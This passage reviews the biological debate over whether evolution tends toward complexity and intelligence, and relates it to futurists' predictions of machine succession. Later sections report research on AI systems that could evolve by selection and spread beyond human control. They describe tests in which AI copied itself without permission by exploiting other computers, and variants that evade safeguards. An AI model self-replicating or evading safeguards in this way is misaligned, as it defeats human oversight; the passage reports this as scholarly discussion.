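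Bacteria are the most common form of life and have almost the minimum complexity that life can have. If evolution pushed everything toward complexity, most of their descendants should have become more complex by now. Gould thought that an average or an extreme could mislead and that the most common value better represents life as a whole, which by that measure has not become more complex. Even among animals, more than 80% of named species are arthropods, such as insects and crabs, and they show no general trend toward larger brains.

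A pure random walk doesn't quite explain why bacteria are still so common. In the table, the share of lineages near the floor falls from 73% to 9%. Their number can still grow if lineages branch, and with a hundred times as many lineages by the end, about twelve times as many would be near the floor. But bacteria probably remain so common mainly because selection keeps them simple, since a small cell that divides quickly does well in many places. Williams's argument from local conditions explains this better than chance does. The random walk is more useful for proving that the record can rise without a push than for describing how bacteria evolved.

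Gould overstated one part of the case. He reported an estimate by the physicist Thomas Gold that bacteria deep in the Earth's crust might weigh at least as much as all life on its surface. A 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo found about 70 billion tonnes of carbon in bacteria and about 450 billion in plants.

A futurist could accept everything else Gould said about bacteria and still object that Moravec never claimed most organisms would become intelligent. Moravec was interested in the leading edge, and Gould agreed that the most complex organisms had become more complex over time. Gould answered that choosing to look only at the leading edge reflects human self-regard. That may be true, but people have practical reasons to care about the most intelligent thing on the planet, even if bacteria outnumber it.

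### How progress got into biology

In *Monad to Man* (1996), Ruse traced how belief in social progress entered biology. Early evolutionists, including Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, took up evolution partly because it suited their hopes for society. In the twentieth century, biologists who wanted their field to be respected as a profession kept talk of progress out of their technical papers. Many still believed in it and said so in books for the public.

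McShea (2023) likewise describes a "purge" from twentieth-century biology of progress and related notions, which biologists considered unscientific and perhaps harmful. Ruse's account also fits what Kelly found when he searched textbook indexes for "trends" and "direction". It may help explain why the futurists were so ready to believe in progress, since readers outside biology are much more likely to pick up a popular book by a famous biologist than a technical paper.

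Gould recognised that where an idea comes from doesn't show whether it is true. As a boy he supported the New York Yankees out of pure bias, but in the 1950s they were also the best team in baseball. He and Niles Eldredge had proposed that species stay much the same for long periods and change in comparatively short bursts. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), first published as a chapter of *The Third Culture* in 1995, he said that having a Marxist father might have made him receptive to this idea, but had nothing to do with whether it was correct. Likewise, the futurists' belief in progress may have come from Victorian optimism, but a critic still has to show that it is wrong.

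### Yudkowsky's charge against Gould

In his post, Yudkowsky accused Gould of the moral equivalent of scientific fraud. According to Yudkowsky, Williams had already defeated the romantic view of progress in 1966, and no serious biologist had put it forward since the 1960s. He said Gould attacked it thirty years later as though biologists still held it, which made him look to the public like the man who had brought order to a confused field. Yudkowsky also quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith, who reported that colleagues thought Gould's ideas "so confused as to be hardly worth bothering with".

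Part of the charge is fair. Gould wrote in his preface that the book contained "a novel argument", although he also said that others had made its broadest point before him. His bibliography lists a 1973 paper in which the palaeontologist Steven Stanley had already proposed that Cope's rule reflects small ancestors. In his discussion of progress as a side effect, Gould credited Williams with the term "effect" but not with having questioned progress thirty years earlier. Few of Gould's readers would have known this, because few laypeople had heard of Williams, although nearly all evolutionary biologists admired him, according to Edge's *George C. Williams*.

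But Yudkowsky was wrong that the older view had died out. In his 1984 lecture, Gould listed leading Darwinians who had supported the idea of evolutionary progress while accepting that selection doesn't require it. Three of the works he cited, by G. Ledyard Stebbins, Bernhard Rensch and Theodosius Dobzhansky, date from 1969, 1971 and 1972. *Full House* also quotes Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in 1992 that progress is "a property of the evolution of life as a whole". Yudkowsky's post lists Wilson among the eminent biologists who had tried to correct Gould, although Wilson had defended the view that Gould was accused of inventing.

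Gould's argument also differs from Williams's, so he can't simply have repeated it. Williams proposed an upper limit on genetic information, while Gould proposed a lower limit on complexity and no upper limit that life had yet come near. Yudkowsky considered this a mistake in Gould's model. If organisms start far below the upper limit, selection should add information faster than errors remove it, so selection would have driven genetic information up early in evolution, and this effect would later have faded. Readers of the post replied, correctly, that complexity can mean many things besides genetic information, and Gould mostly meant the complexity of bodies.

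Both men allowed that intelligence might be an exception. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky defended one kind of recent progress, in the "quality of vertebrate brain software", though he thought that animals had lost other abilities in exchange. Gould could imagine an argument that mammals benefit from more flexible brains, but he also thought that complicated bodies have more parts that can fail, and he saw no reason to expect a general advantage.

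Richard Dawkins questioned Gould's definition of progress in a review of *Full House*. In a comment printed with Gould's 1995 chapter, the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed that evolution shows no progress, but said that Williams, Dawkins and Maynard Smith would not have claimed that selection explains the largest patterns in the history of life. In another comment on the chapter, the philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that Gould tied belief in progress to belief in gradual change and pervasive adaptation, although a biologist can hold any of these beliefs without the others.

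### Why Gould thought culture was different

Gould rejected the idea that evolution progresses, but in the last chapter of *Full House* he wrote that human culture can show a driven trend toward better technology. He saw no evidence that the typical human body or brain had changed in 100,000 years, yet people had produced farming, cities and skyscrapers within the last 10,000.

He gave two reasons for the difference. People can pass on what they learn, an advantage that Farmer and Belin also described. People can also combine traditions, so a traveller who sees a foreign wheel can go home and make one, whereas species that have separated don't rejoin. The second contrast is slightly overstated, because bacteria exchange genes and complex cells arose when one microbe took in another. But such mergers are rare among animals, while people borrow from other cultures all the time.

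Because the two processes work so differently, Gould regretted the phrase "cultural evolution" and preferred "cultural change", though researchers who study how ideas vary and spread have kept the older term. The distinction matters for the futurists' argument because Kurzweil put cells, brains and computers on one curve. If Gould was right, that curve joins two unrelated processes. In the first, a few lineages drifted toward greater complexity while most stayed near the minimum, and in the second, which began with culture, people accumulated inventions on purpose.

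If evolution has no direction, the futurists can't claim that advancing technology continues a trend billions of years old, though their claims about the speed of technology, which Gould accepted, are unaffected.

Gould denied that technical advance was guaranteed even within culture. Imperial China gave up its ocean-going ships when it might have explored the New World. Japan's rulers had taken power with the help of Western muskets, but in the early 1640s they cut off nearly all Western trade and banned most of what they had imported. They allowed only two Dutch ships a year, which had to land at an artificial island in Nagasaki. The policy lasted about two centuries, so a determined government can hold back technology for a long time. It ended in the 1850s, when American warships forced Japan to open its ports, the kind of outcome Vinge's argument from competition predicts.

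Gould also expected culture to run into limits sooner than natural evolution does, because it changes so much faster. His example was New York's skyscrapers. The tallest rose from 386 feet in 1899 to 1,250 in 1931, and later record-holders added less than 10% each. He took this as a sign that builders were nearing a limit. But the Burj Khalifa, which opened in Dubai in 2010, stands 2,717 feet tall, more than 60% taller than the previous record-holder. Like Modis, Gould had trouble saying where the limits were, though he thought science was still very far from reaching its limit.

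### No direct exchange

None of the three biologists, Williams, Gould and Ruse, seems to have answered the machine-succession authors directly. The bibliography of *Full House* lists none of those authors, and Gould's examples of belief in progress come from a football player, letters from readers, a self-help book, a school textbook, an article in *Science* and Wilson. The biologists' arguments apply to the futurists' first claim, that evolution moves toward intelligence, but they were written against other opponents.

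The two sides came closest to a direct exchange in *The Third Culture*, where Gould said flatly that there is no progress in evolution and other scientists commented on his work. One was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had argued in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and be our children. He praised the way Gould combined many kinds of evidence but did not discuss whether evolution has a direction. Farmer, Belin's co-author on artificial life, called Gould a clear thinker who didn't know or care about complexity theory, and guessed that he would see little value in artificial life.

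## The biologists who saw a direction but no promise

Gould treated progress as growth in complexity. Richard Dawkins objected to that definition in *Human chauvinism. Review of Full House by Stephen Jay Gould* (1997). He agreed that ranking species by their likeness to people is vain, but thought biologists could judge each lineage by how well it suits its own way of life. He said a lineage progresses when it builds up features that work together to serve an adaptation.

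The eye is the usual example. A patch of light-sensitive cells can detect a passing shadow. If the patch curves into a cup, the animal can tell where the light comes from, and a lens then gives it a sharp image. Each change helps the animal see, which anyone who knows some optics can check without using humans as the standard. Even *Sacculina*, the barnacle Gould cited as a case of simplification, made progress in this sense when it evolved roots for draining a crab's blood.

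### Arms races

Dawkins also needed to explain why improvement would continue over millions of years. His explanation was that a species' enemies tend to get steadily better too, in what biologists call an arms race. When cheetahs become faster, selection favors faster gazelles, and then still faster cheetahs.

In a *New Yorker* essay adapted from his book *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright (1999) used arms races to argue against Gould. Gould had argued that species track local conditions, which change at random. Wright replied that a species' surroundings consist largely of other living things, which have grown more complex on average, as Gould admitted, and that adapting to them therefore gives a species' evolution a direction. His example of an arms race was the bombardier beetle, which mixes chemicals from two compartments and sprays attackers with the scalding result. Skunks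 and one species of mouse have evolved ways to make the beetle waste its spray, and then eat it.

Wright complained that Gould's two books on the subject never mention arms races. This makes Gould sound more careless than he was, since he had discussed Darwin's similar argument about competition and answered that mass extinctions interrupt it. Wright also said that Gould could explain three million years of growth in human brains only as a long run of lucky coin flips. But the chance of ten rises in a row is 1 in 1,024, so about five of every 5,000 lineages would have such a run by luck, and people pay special attention to this one because it is their own. Wright also reported the brain researcher Harry Jerison's finding that brains grew in many kinds of mammal, which is a better argument.

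Arms races can also come to an end. Suppose that a predator and its prey take turns to evolve, and that the best speed for either is

best speed = 10 + k × opponent's speed

where k measures how strongly one side's gains reward gains by the other. If k is 0.5, the speeds at successive turns are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they never pass 20. If k is 1, speed rises by 10 at every turn, and if k is above 1 the rises get larger. For animals, k probably falls as speed increases, because light, fast legs break more easily and use food that could have gone to raising young. Feedback between enemies can thus produce a long climb without the endless acceleration that Kurzweil's law requires.

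Arms races do not favor intelligence in particular, either. The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries enough poison to kill a person, because the garter snakes that eat it have evolved resistance. There is no sign that this arms race has made either animal more intelligent.

### Convergence

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, helped describe the Burgess Shale animals, and Gould praised his work in *Wonderful Life*. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) and *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from Gould's. His main evidence was convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features that their common ancestor lacked. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor did not. Conway Morris reasoned that only a few designs work well, so lineages evolve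 them repeatedly. He thought a replay of the history of life would produce different species with familiar abilities, including something like human intelligence.

Wright made a similar case with a lottery. Any one ticket needs great luck to win, but it takes no luck for some ticket to win, and he thought the same was true of lineages evolving intelligence. He pointed out that eyes have evolved dozens of times and flight at least three times. Parts of human intelligence are also widespread. Chimpanzees make tools, vervet monkeys have different warning calls for snakes, eagles and leopards, and teams of male dolphins form alliances with other teams.

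This is a good answer to Gould's claim that the loss of one lineage would have ruled out intelligence, but it does not show that a winner was likely. Suppose that a planet like Earth produces λ separate origins of technological intelligence on average. If these origins occur independently of each other,

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−λ)

If λ is 3, the chance is 95%, and if λ is 0.01, it is 1%. Human existence does little to show which figure is closer, since anyone who asks the question must live where intelligence evolved at least once. The evidence for eyes is much better, because biologists can count many origins on one planet. They still have to count carefully, since octopuses and vertebrates inherited some of the same eye-building genes from their common ancestor.

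Australia comes closer to a replay. Its mammals evolved largely apart from those elsewhere for more than 30 million years, and they included a marsupial wolf, a marsupial mole and gliding possums, but nothing like an ape. The time may have been too short or the continent too small for one to evolve. Still, the Australian case suggests that convergence is more dependable for some ways of life than others.

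Convergence also fits poorly with Kurzweil's law. If lineages evolve the same kind of eye because few designs work, they will have little left to improve once they have it. Conway Morris gave reasons to expect intelligent animals to evolve, but those reasons do not imply that the animals would build their own replacements.

### Wright's case from cooperation

*Nonzero* takes its title from game theory. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain by cooperating, unlike in a zero-sum game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Wright's examples included the Shoshone of the American West, who usually foraged in small family groups but joined together to drive rabbits into nets too large for one family to use.

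Wright thought that history creates more and more games of this kind. Writing, money, roads and telephones let people cooperate with strangers farther away. Societies that take advantage of this tend to grow richer and stronger, and their neighbours copy them or lose to them. Over thousands of years, villages have thus given way to chiefdoms, states and worldwide trade. Competition between groups drives cooperation within them, and the direction can persist even when empires collapse.

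Wright's argument is plausible as a description of the past 10,000 years, but it does not determine who benefits. If two partners gain 10 by cooperating, they can divide it equally or 9 to 1, and the weaker one still does better than by refusing. Partners also need something to offer, so the argument gives machines a reason to cooperate with people only as long as people are useful to them.

Wright himself made only a modest claim about the direction he saw. In his essay, he called the history of life "vaguely suggestive" of a higher purpose and admitted that natural selection works through death and suffering.

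### Inventions that change later evolution

At the 1987 workshop in Los Alamos where Moravec spoke about a genetic takeover, Dawkins gave a talk called "The Evolution of Evolvability". He had written a computer program that drew branching figures from nine "genes". The user picked a favourite, the program drew slightly altered offspring, and the user picked again. When Dawkins added genes for symmetry and for repeated body segments, he could breed many forms that the first version could not produce. He suggested that some inventions in real life, such as segmented bodies, had likewise made later evolution richer. In his 1997 review he was willing to call such inventions progressive.

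*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) explains how this can happen without selection looking ahead, which Williams had shown it cannot do. The paper proposes five major changes in the architecture of animal nervous systems. Selection may have favoured a new architecture because it worked more efficiently or failed less often. New kinds of thinking could evolve later as a result, but they were not why the architecture spread.

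Evolvability is the closest thing in biology to Kurzweil's claim that each stage of evolution speeds up the next. It only partly supports him, because traits such as segmentation, which is found in both leeches and people, widen the range of possibilities without favoring any direction.

### The major transitions

In 1995 John Maynard Smith and the Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a book and a paper on what they called the major transitions in evolution. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight in their scheme. Most involve a change in how living things store information or pass it on:

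| Before | After | What changed in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Free copying molecules | Molecules in compartments | Molecules in one compartment pass to the next generation together |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Linked genes get copied at the same time, so none can outrun the rest |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA and protein | DNA stores the information and proteins do most of the work |
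| Simple cells | Complex cells | One cell contains the genes of two formerly separate microbes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Offspring combine genes from two parents |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Cells with the same genes also inherit which of them are active |
| Solitary animals | Colonies, as in ants | A few members reproduce for the whole colony |
| Primate societies | Human societies | Language can carry an unlimited range of messages |

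Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to grow more complex, and no evidence that they do, even though the list looks like a ladder. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they wanted to explain how complexity had built up in certain lineages. They insisted that each transition must have immediately benefited the genes or cells involved, whatever it made possible later. Most bacteria have gone through no further transition since they evolved.

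A lineage that goes through a transition often cannot go back, because its parts lose the ability to live alone. This ratchet lets the most complex organisms become more complex from time to time, but it does not push life as a whole toward greater complexity.

A transition also needs a way to stop the parts from competing with the whole. In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) models the origin of life as a partnership between simple cells and copying molecules. The molecules may have begun as parasites, selected only for copying themselves quickly. They could become lasting partners only once their copying was tied to cell division, much as Barricelli's clusters lasted only after he limited how often parasites could reproduce.

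Critics have objected that the eight transitions do not all belong together. Separate microbes merged to form complex cells, but people who acquired language went on reproducing as individuals. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes a narrower approach that counts only events in which separate units become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. It leaves out sex and language. Biologists therefore use "major transition" to mean either the appearance of a new individual or a new way of handling information. Forecasts about AI differ greatly depending on which meaning the forecaster has in mind.

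### What happened to the older units

Moravec expected machines to put human DNA "out of a job". In most of the major transitions, though, the older units survived inside something larger, as genes do in chromosomes and cells do in bodies. Others never joined, and *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler forms of life, such as bacteria, still live beside more complex ones. These precedents suggest that machines might absorb humans or live beside them rather than drive them to extinction.

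Units that joined a larger whole lost much of their independence. The mitochondria that supply human cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria, which would have had thousands of genes. These mitochondria now have 37 and cannot live outside a cell. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that such simplification has happened repeatedly, and suggests this is because simple parts are easier to control, even if clever ones are more useful.

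The precedents are weaker evidence against extinction than they appear, because the narrower definition counts an event as a major transition only if the older units become parts of a larger one. It excludes any case where a newcomer wiped out its predecessors, however often this happened.

Survival also depends on whether one counts the organisms or what they carried. Organisms with DNA and proteins have probably replaced every organism that relied on RNA alone, yet RNA itself remains. In the same way, human knowledge could survive in machines after humans went extinct, and Moravec would have regarded that as continuity.

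### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued that humans and AI could become a single unit of selection. He started from an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put mixtures of the strains into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to equal numbers and used each to start two new wells. After 35 rounds, both strains were still present. When the researchers picked wells at random instead, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, took over every well.

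The bacteria had no prior partnership, so a rule imposed from outside made the two strains succeed or fail together. Rainey thought that a law could do the same for people. If every child received an AI device containing a copy of what was on the parents' devices, pairs of humans and devices would vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, which is enough for selection to occur. Over time, selection would favour pairs that worked well together, and the partners would come to depend more on each other.

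The experiment took 70 days, but 35 human generations take about 875 years, so selection on families could hardly keep up with the changes in AI that the futurists expected within decades. The copying rule also doesn't describe how people get AI now. A child who starts using a chatbot gets the current version from a company, and it resembles other children's chatbots far more than the one the child's parents first used.

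A later proposal does not require each device to have offspring. In the opening of *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), reproduced by Bownds (2025), Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg imagined a worldwide AI system that does not copy itself but becomes part of how societies work. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people could supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Hochberg said this change would not necessarily be a threat, since in many earlier transitions the parts had lost some autonomy and more stable forms of organisation had emerged.

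Rainey was more exact in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He wrote that an AI system can change how selection acts on people without reproducing, but that humans and AI would form a full evolutionary individual only if the combination itself reproduced. People's growing dependence on AI is therefore not enough to make them one individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes the same point about human societies, whose members depend on each other more than ever although the societies do not have offspring.

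Companies might meet Rainey's condition sooner than families. If a company stored its routines, training methods and decision-making methods in an AI system, its owners could copy the system and hire new people to work with it, creating a second company much like the first. Competition would then favour companies that copied themselves well. Rainey expected them to select, train and keep workers who complied with the system's decisions. This could happen within years. It resembles Dyson's comparison of people with cells that lose their freedom in a larger body.

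People might not control the result of merging with machines. One of the two microbes that merged into complex cells gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warned that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they had made the machines, because selection acts on a combination regardless of where its parts came from.

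### AI that evolves on its own

Szathmáry fears an outcome closer to Moravec's. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies the idea of major transitions to AI systems that could evolve by natural selection. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems get copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems spread by themselves and people lose control. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry warned that such AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". The older units need not survive this kind of transition, because it changes the carrier of information.

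Imperfect control could make matters worse. If a safeguard deletes 99.9% of ordinary copies but none of a rare variant that can evade it, the ratio of that variant to ordinary copies rises a thousandfold each time. A variant that starts as one copy in a million makes up half the survivors after two rounds. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. The danger does not depend on great intelligence either. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of animals even though it has no brain.

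The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that AI systems are more like dogs than wolves, because people decide which ones to keep and mostly keep the helpful and obedient ones. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, keeps the versions that do well on tests set by people. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power. Boudry added that chess programs now play far better than any person but are no harder to control than before.

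Chess programs are a weak comparison, because skill at chess does not help a program copy itself, while skill at writing software might. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability did not come from natural selection, but argue that it could let natural selection begin. They also doubt that breeders can judge complex systems safely, since testing behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

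Copying alone does not make a major transition. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks noted that AI systems are becoming larger and more complex and are starting to work in teams, but that such changes also happen in ordinary evolution. He would accept a lasting partnership that produced a new kind of individual, or a new realm of intelligent life, as a major transition. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape and reproduce without supervision. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and agrees with Szathmáry's group that people should probably ban systems that copy themselves in the wild.

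## What the evidence shows about complexity and intelligence

The futurists' first claim was that evolution moves toward intelligence. This combines two questions that biologists can study separately: whether living things tend to become more complex, and whether they tend to become more intelligent. A trend toward complexity would not establish a trend toward intelligence, since an animal can gain new kinds of limb without becoming more intelligent.

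### Three tests for a driven trend

Gould used a random walk to show that average and maximum complexity can rise even if nothing favours complexity. Biologists therefore need more than a rising average to show that a trend is driven.

The most direct test, described by Gould, is to take lineages well above the minimum complexity and count how often their descendants gained complexity and how often they lost it. If gains clearly outnumber losses, the trend is driven.

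Biologists can also track the simplest members of a group. If nothing favours complexity, some lineages stay near the lowest possible level, while a strong push towards complexity would carry nearly all of them away from it. If each lineage in Gould's model had a 60% chance of rising at every step, then after 10,000 steps even the lowest of 1,000 lineages would typically be about 1,700 steps above that level. A rise in a group's minimum complexity is therefore good evidence of a driven trend, unless the group is losing species, because the simplest ones may just have died out. A stable minimum is harder to interpret. The survival of bacteria rules out a strong push on all of life, but not a weak one or one that affects only animals.

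The last test compares subgroups with the whole group. Suppose most species in a group are fairly simple and a few are very complex, so a graph of their complexity has a long tail on one side. A floor on complexity can produce that tail even if nothing pushes species toward greater complexity. But a subgroup far above the floor should not show the same skew unless something pushes its members in that direction. If most subgroups do show it, the trend is probably driven.

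### Four kinds of complexity

All three tests need a way to measure complexity. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, proposed counting the different types of part or interaction in an animal and ignoring what they do. By this definition, a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. McShea accepted that this sounds perverse, but he chose it because researchers who define complexity by what impressive organisms such as humans can do will almost certainly find a trend with humans at the top. He thought the list of major transitions had this fault, since he could find no consistent standard of complexity in it except closeness to humans.

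McShea distinguished four kinds of complexity and reviewed the evidence for each in many-celled animals:

| Kind | What to count | Evidence by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Different types of cell, limb or bone | Animals gained cell types early in their history |
| Interactions | Independent influences on how a body grows | Early snails gained new ways of coiling their shells |
| Levels of parts | Wholes nested inside larger wholes, such as animals in a colony | Colonies became more common among sponges and less common among corals |
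| Levels of control | Steps in the chain by which early growth directs later growth | Signs of an increase in arthropods as a whole, but not in trilobites |

These four kinds of complexity can't be added into a total. A balloon is larger than a cannonball by volume but smaller by weight, and nobody can say which is larger overall. In the same way, a trilobite might have fewer types of part than a person but more interactions among them.

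McShea found good evidence of a trend across animals as a whole for only one kind of complexity, the number of types of part, and only early in their history. Even this evidence relied on counts of cell types in modern species in place of ancient ones. Biologists have also studied the cells of vertebrates, especially humans, far more closely than those of worms, so they have probably distinguished more types in vertebrates. Researchers had also tended to study groups in which they could already see an increase. Most of the groups they examined did show one, but McShea thought the sample too small and recommended "emphatic agnosticism".

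### Backbones, shells and limbs

McShea had done his own test on backbones, which are simple if all the vertebrae are alike and complex if they differ. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* reports that he measured the vertebrae along six dimensions, such as length and thickness. He compared ancestors with descendants from about 30 million years later in five groups of mammals: squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. Most comparisons showed no significant change, and decreases in some pairs offset the few increases in others.

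A small sample can easily miss a modest bias. Suppose that 60% of all changes are increases and a biologist observes ten changes. By the usual statistical standard, the biologist would need at least nine increases to rule out chance, and would see that many less than 5% of the time. McShea's result therefore counts against a strong push toward complex backbones but provides little evidence about a weak one.

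The geologist Tim Lutz and the palaeontologist George Boyajian found the same balance in a larger sample of ammonoids, extinct relatives of the nautilus. Ammonoids divided their shells with internal walls, and the lines where the walls met the shell became more intricate over time, a standard example of growing complexity. Boyajian and Lutz measured these lines in 615 genera. A descendant was as likely to have a simpler line than its ancestor as a more intricate one, although the most intricate lines appeared late. Genera with intricate lines lasted no longer than the others, so there was no sign that complexity helped them survive.

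In 2023 biologists studied the mammal backbone again with far more data and got a more mixed result. They collected the numbers of neck, chest and lower-back vertebrae in 1,136 living species and used the mammal family tree to estimate the numbers in their ancestors. Their main complexity scores were higher when vertebrae were spread more evenly among the backbone's regions. Increases in these scores outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, and lineages with high scores tended to gain more. But in the subgroup test, lopsidedness within subgroups accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the total. The biologists concluded that passive processes explained most of the pattern and a push explained some of it.

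This method may understate a push toward complexity, because its estimates of ancestors fall within the range of living species and would miss any rise that every lineage shared. The scores also have little to do with anything the futurists cared about. A southern long-nosed armadillo, with 21 vertebrae in the three regions, scores higher than a two-toed sloth with 32, because 23 of the sloth's vertebrae are in its chest.

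The best case for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, such as crabs and shrimps. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how far crustaceans' limbs had specialised for different tasks. Complexity rose over time among 66 groups in the fossil record. They also paired extinct groups, more than 250 million years old, with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases in 12 pairs would happen about 2% of the time. New groups also tended to have more types of limb than the average for their day, and groups with many similar limbs were more likely to die out.

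There is a plausible reason for evolution to push toward greater complexity. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis*, a recent study of a fossil arthropod from the Burgess Shale, explains in its introduction that limbs used only for feeding no longer have to be good for walking too.

According to the same study, the overall increase is clear, but its origin, speed and pattern are poorly understood. If the early crustaceans were close to the minimum complexity, some of the increases may also have happened because their limbs could hardly have become more alike.

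Adamowicz compared looking at many separate branches to replaying the tape of evolution, the experiment Gould had thought impossible. But Science 2.0's *Increased complexity* quotes her warning that the result applies to animals with bodies made of repeated units and "does not describe the history of all life", since bacteria are simple and very successful.

To settle the question for animals, biologists would need to pick lineages at random, rather than ones that already show a trend, and compare fossil ancestors with their descendants. If increases clearly outnumbered decreases in most lineages, the trend would be driven. Biologists would have to repeat the test for each of McShea's four kinds of complexity, and the answers might differ.

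### Brain size in mammals

None of these measurements concerns intelligence. McShea expected the human brain to be extraordinarily complex in some sense, but he expected the same of the feathery tentacles of some marine worms.

Biologists can't give problem-solving tests to extinct animals, so they often study brain size instead. Large animals have large brains partly because they have large bodies, so a more useful measure is relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body weight. In the nineteenth century the palaeontologists Othniel Marsh and Édouard Lartet proposed that relative brain size had risen throughout the history of mammals.

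Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this rule on 1,504 species. They first corrected how researchers calculate the brain weight expected for a given body weight. A 10% heavier body goes with a smaller percentage increase in brain weight in large mammals than in small ones. Earlier studies had assumed the increase was the same at every size, which made the brains of very large mammals look too small for their bodies.

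Venditti and colleagues estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the family tree, and added up the changes along each species' ancestry. If the species with the most change behind them also have the largest relative brains, most of that change must have been upward. Mammals as a whole showed this pattern, but when the researchers examined the orders separately, they found the trend in only three: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. The other orders showed no trend, even when combined.

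The three orders include a large share of mammal species, since rodents alone make up about 40%. Still, the result contradicts the idea of a general rise. It also shows the value of looking at subgroups, because a few of them produced the overall trend. Relative brain size changed very fast on the branch that led to elephants, but the wider group they belong to shows no lasting direction, so the change was a single burst rather than a trend.

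Brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while bodies grew on fewer than 65%, and relative brain size kept rising for over 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, the rate of change was 23 times the background rate for mammals. Wright was therefore right to doubt that human brains grew through a long run of luck. But the explanation has to be something particular to primates and a few other groups. Venditti and colleagues list several candidates, including social life, diet and hand-eye coordination, without choosing among them.

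Brain size is an imperfect guide to intelligence, and the study relied on living species. Casts of the insides of fossil skulls would give direct evidence about ancestors. To show that selection generally favours intelligence, biologists would have to find that brain size increased in most lineages of mammals, birds, fish and invertebrates, and that larger brains went with better problem-solving.

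### The debate between Mayr and Sagan

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1995), the two men argued about whether astronomers were likely to detect radio signals from other civilizations. Both expected life to exist on other planets, but they disagreed about how often it becomes intelligent.

Mayr looked for intelligence in each branch of the tree of life. For about two billion years, bacteria and similar cells were the only living things, and none of their lineages became intelligent. Nor did any of the millions of species of plants and fungi. Of some 60 to 80 early animal lineages, only the one that includes the vertebrates led to what Mayr considered genuine intelligence. Within that lineage, only one of about 24 orders of mammals led to humans. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth. Only one had built a civilization, whereas eyes had evolved scores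 of times.

He saw two possible reasons. Either selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to evolve. In support of the second, he pointed out that brains use a lot of energy and that the human lineage acquired its present brain only in the last 6% of its roughly five million years. According to one theory he cited, mothers first had to give up climbing trees so that their arms were free to carry helpless infants.

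Sagan agreed that evolution does not plan ahead, but he thought that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He saw an overall trend toward intelligence in the fossil record. He also thought Mayr was asking for too close a copy of humans, since any creature that can build a radio telescope would count. Even if each route to such a creature is unlikely, there may be so many routes that the total chance is substantial.

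Mayr replied that if being smart were better, then bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart. Sagan answered that some early single-celled organisms had, because humans are their descendants. Neither reply settles the question, because it depends on Sagan's condition "other things being equal", which is seldom met. A plant that can't move would gain little from a brain and would have to supply it with energy. The results on brain size suggest that growing smarter has repeatedly been an advantage for primates, but not for mammals in general.

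Sagan had a better answer to Mayr's figure of 50 billion species, writing, "It seems to me he cannot have it both ways." He argued that if we can generalise from Earth, other Earth-like planets should also have enormous numbers of species, and at least one of those species should develop technology well before the planet's star dies. Otherwise, Mayr's figure proves nothing about other planets.

A short calculation supports Sagan. If each species has a 1 in 50 billion chance of building a civilization, a planet with 50 billion species will produce one on average. By the formula used earlier for Conway Morris's argument, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Taken at face value, Mayr's figure therefore makes intelligence more likely than not on a planet like Earth, even though it seems to show that intelligence is rare.

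Mayr ended by allowing that intelligent life might exist elsewhere, but he thought no one was likely to detect it. Sagan argued for searching. In 1982 he had organised a petition based on the principle that no argument made in advance could replace a search. Gould signed it, although he thought that most replays of the history of life on Earth would never produce intelligence.

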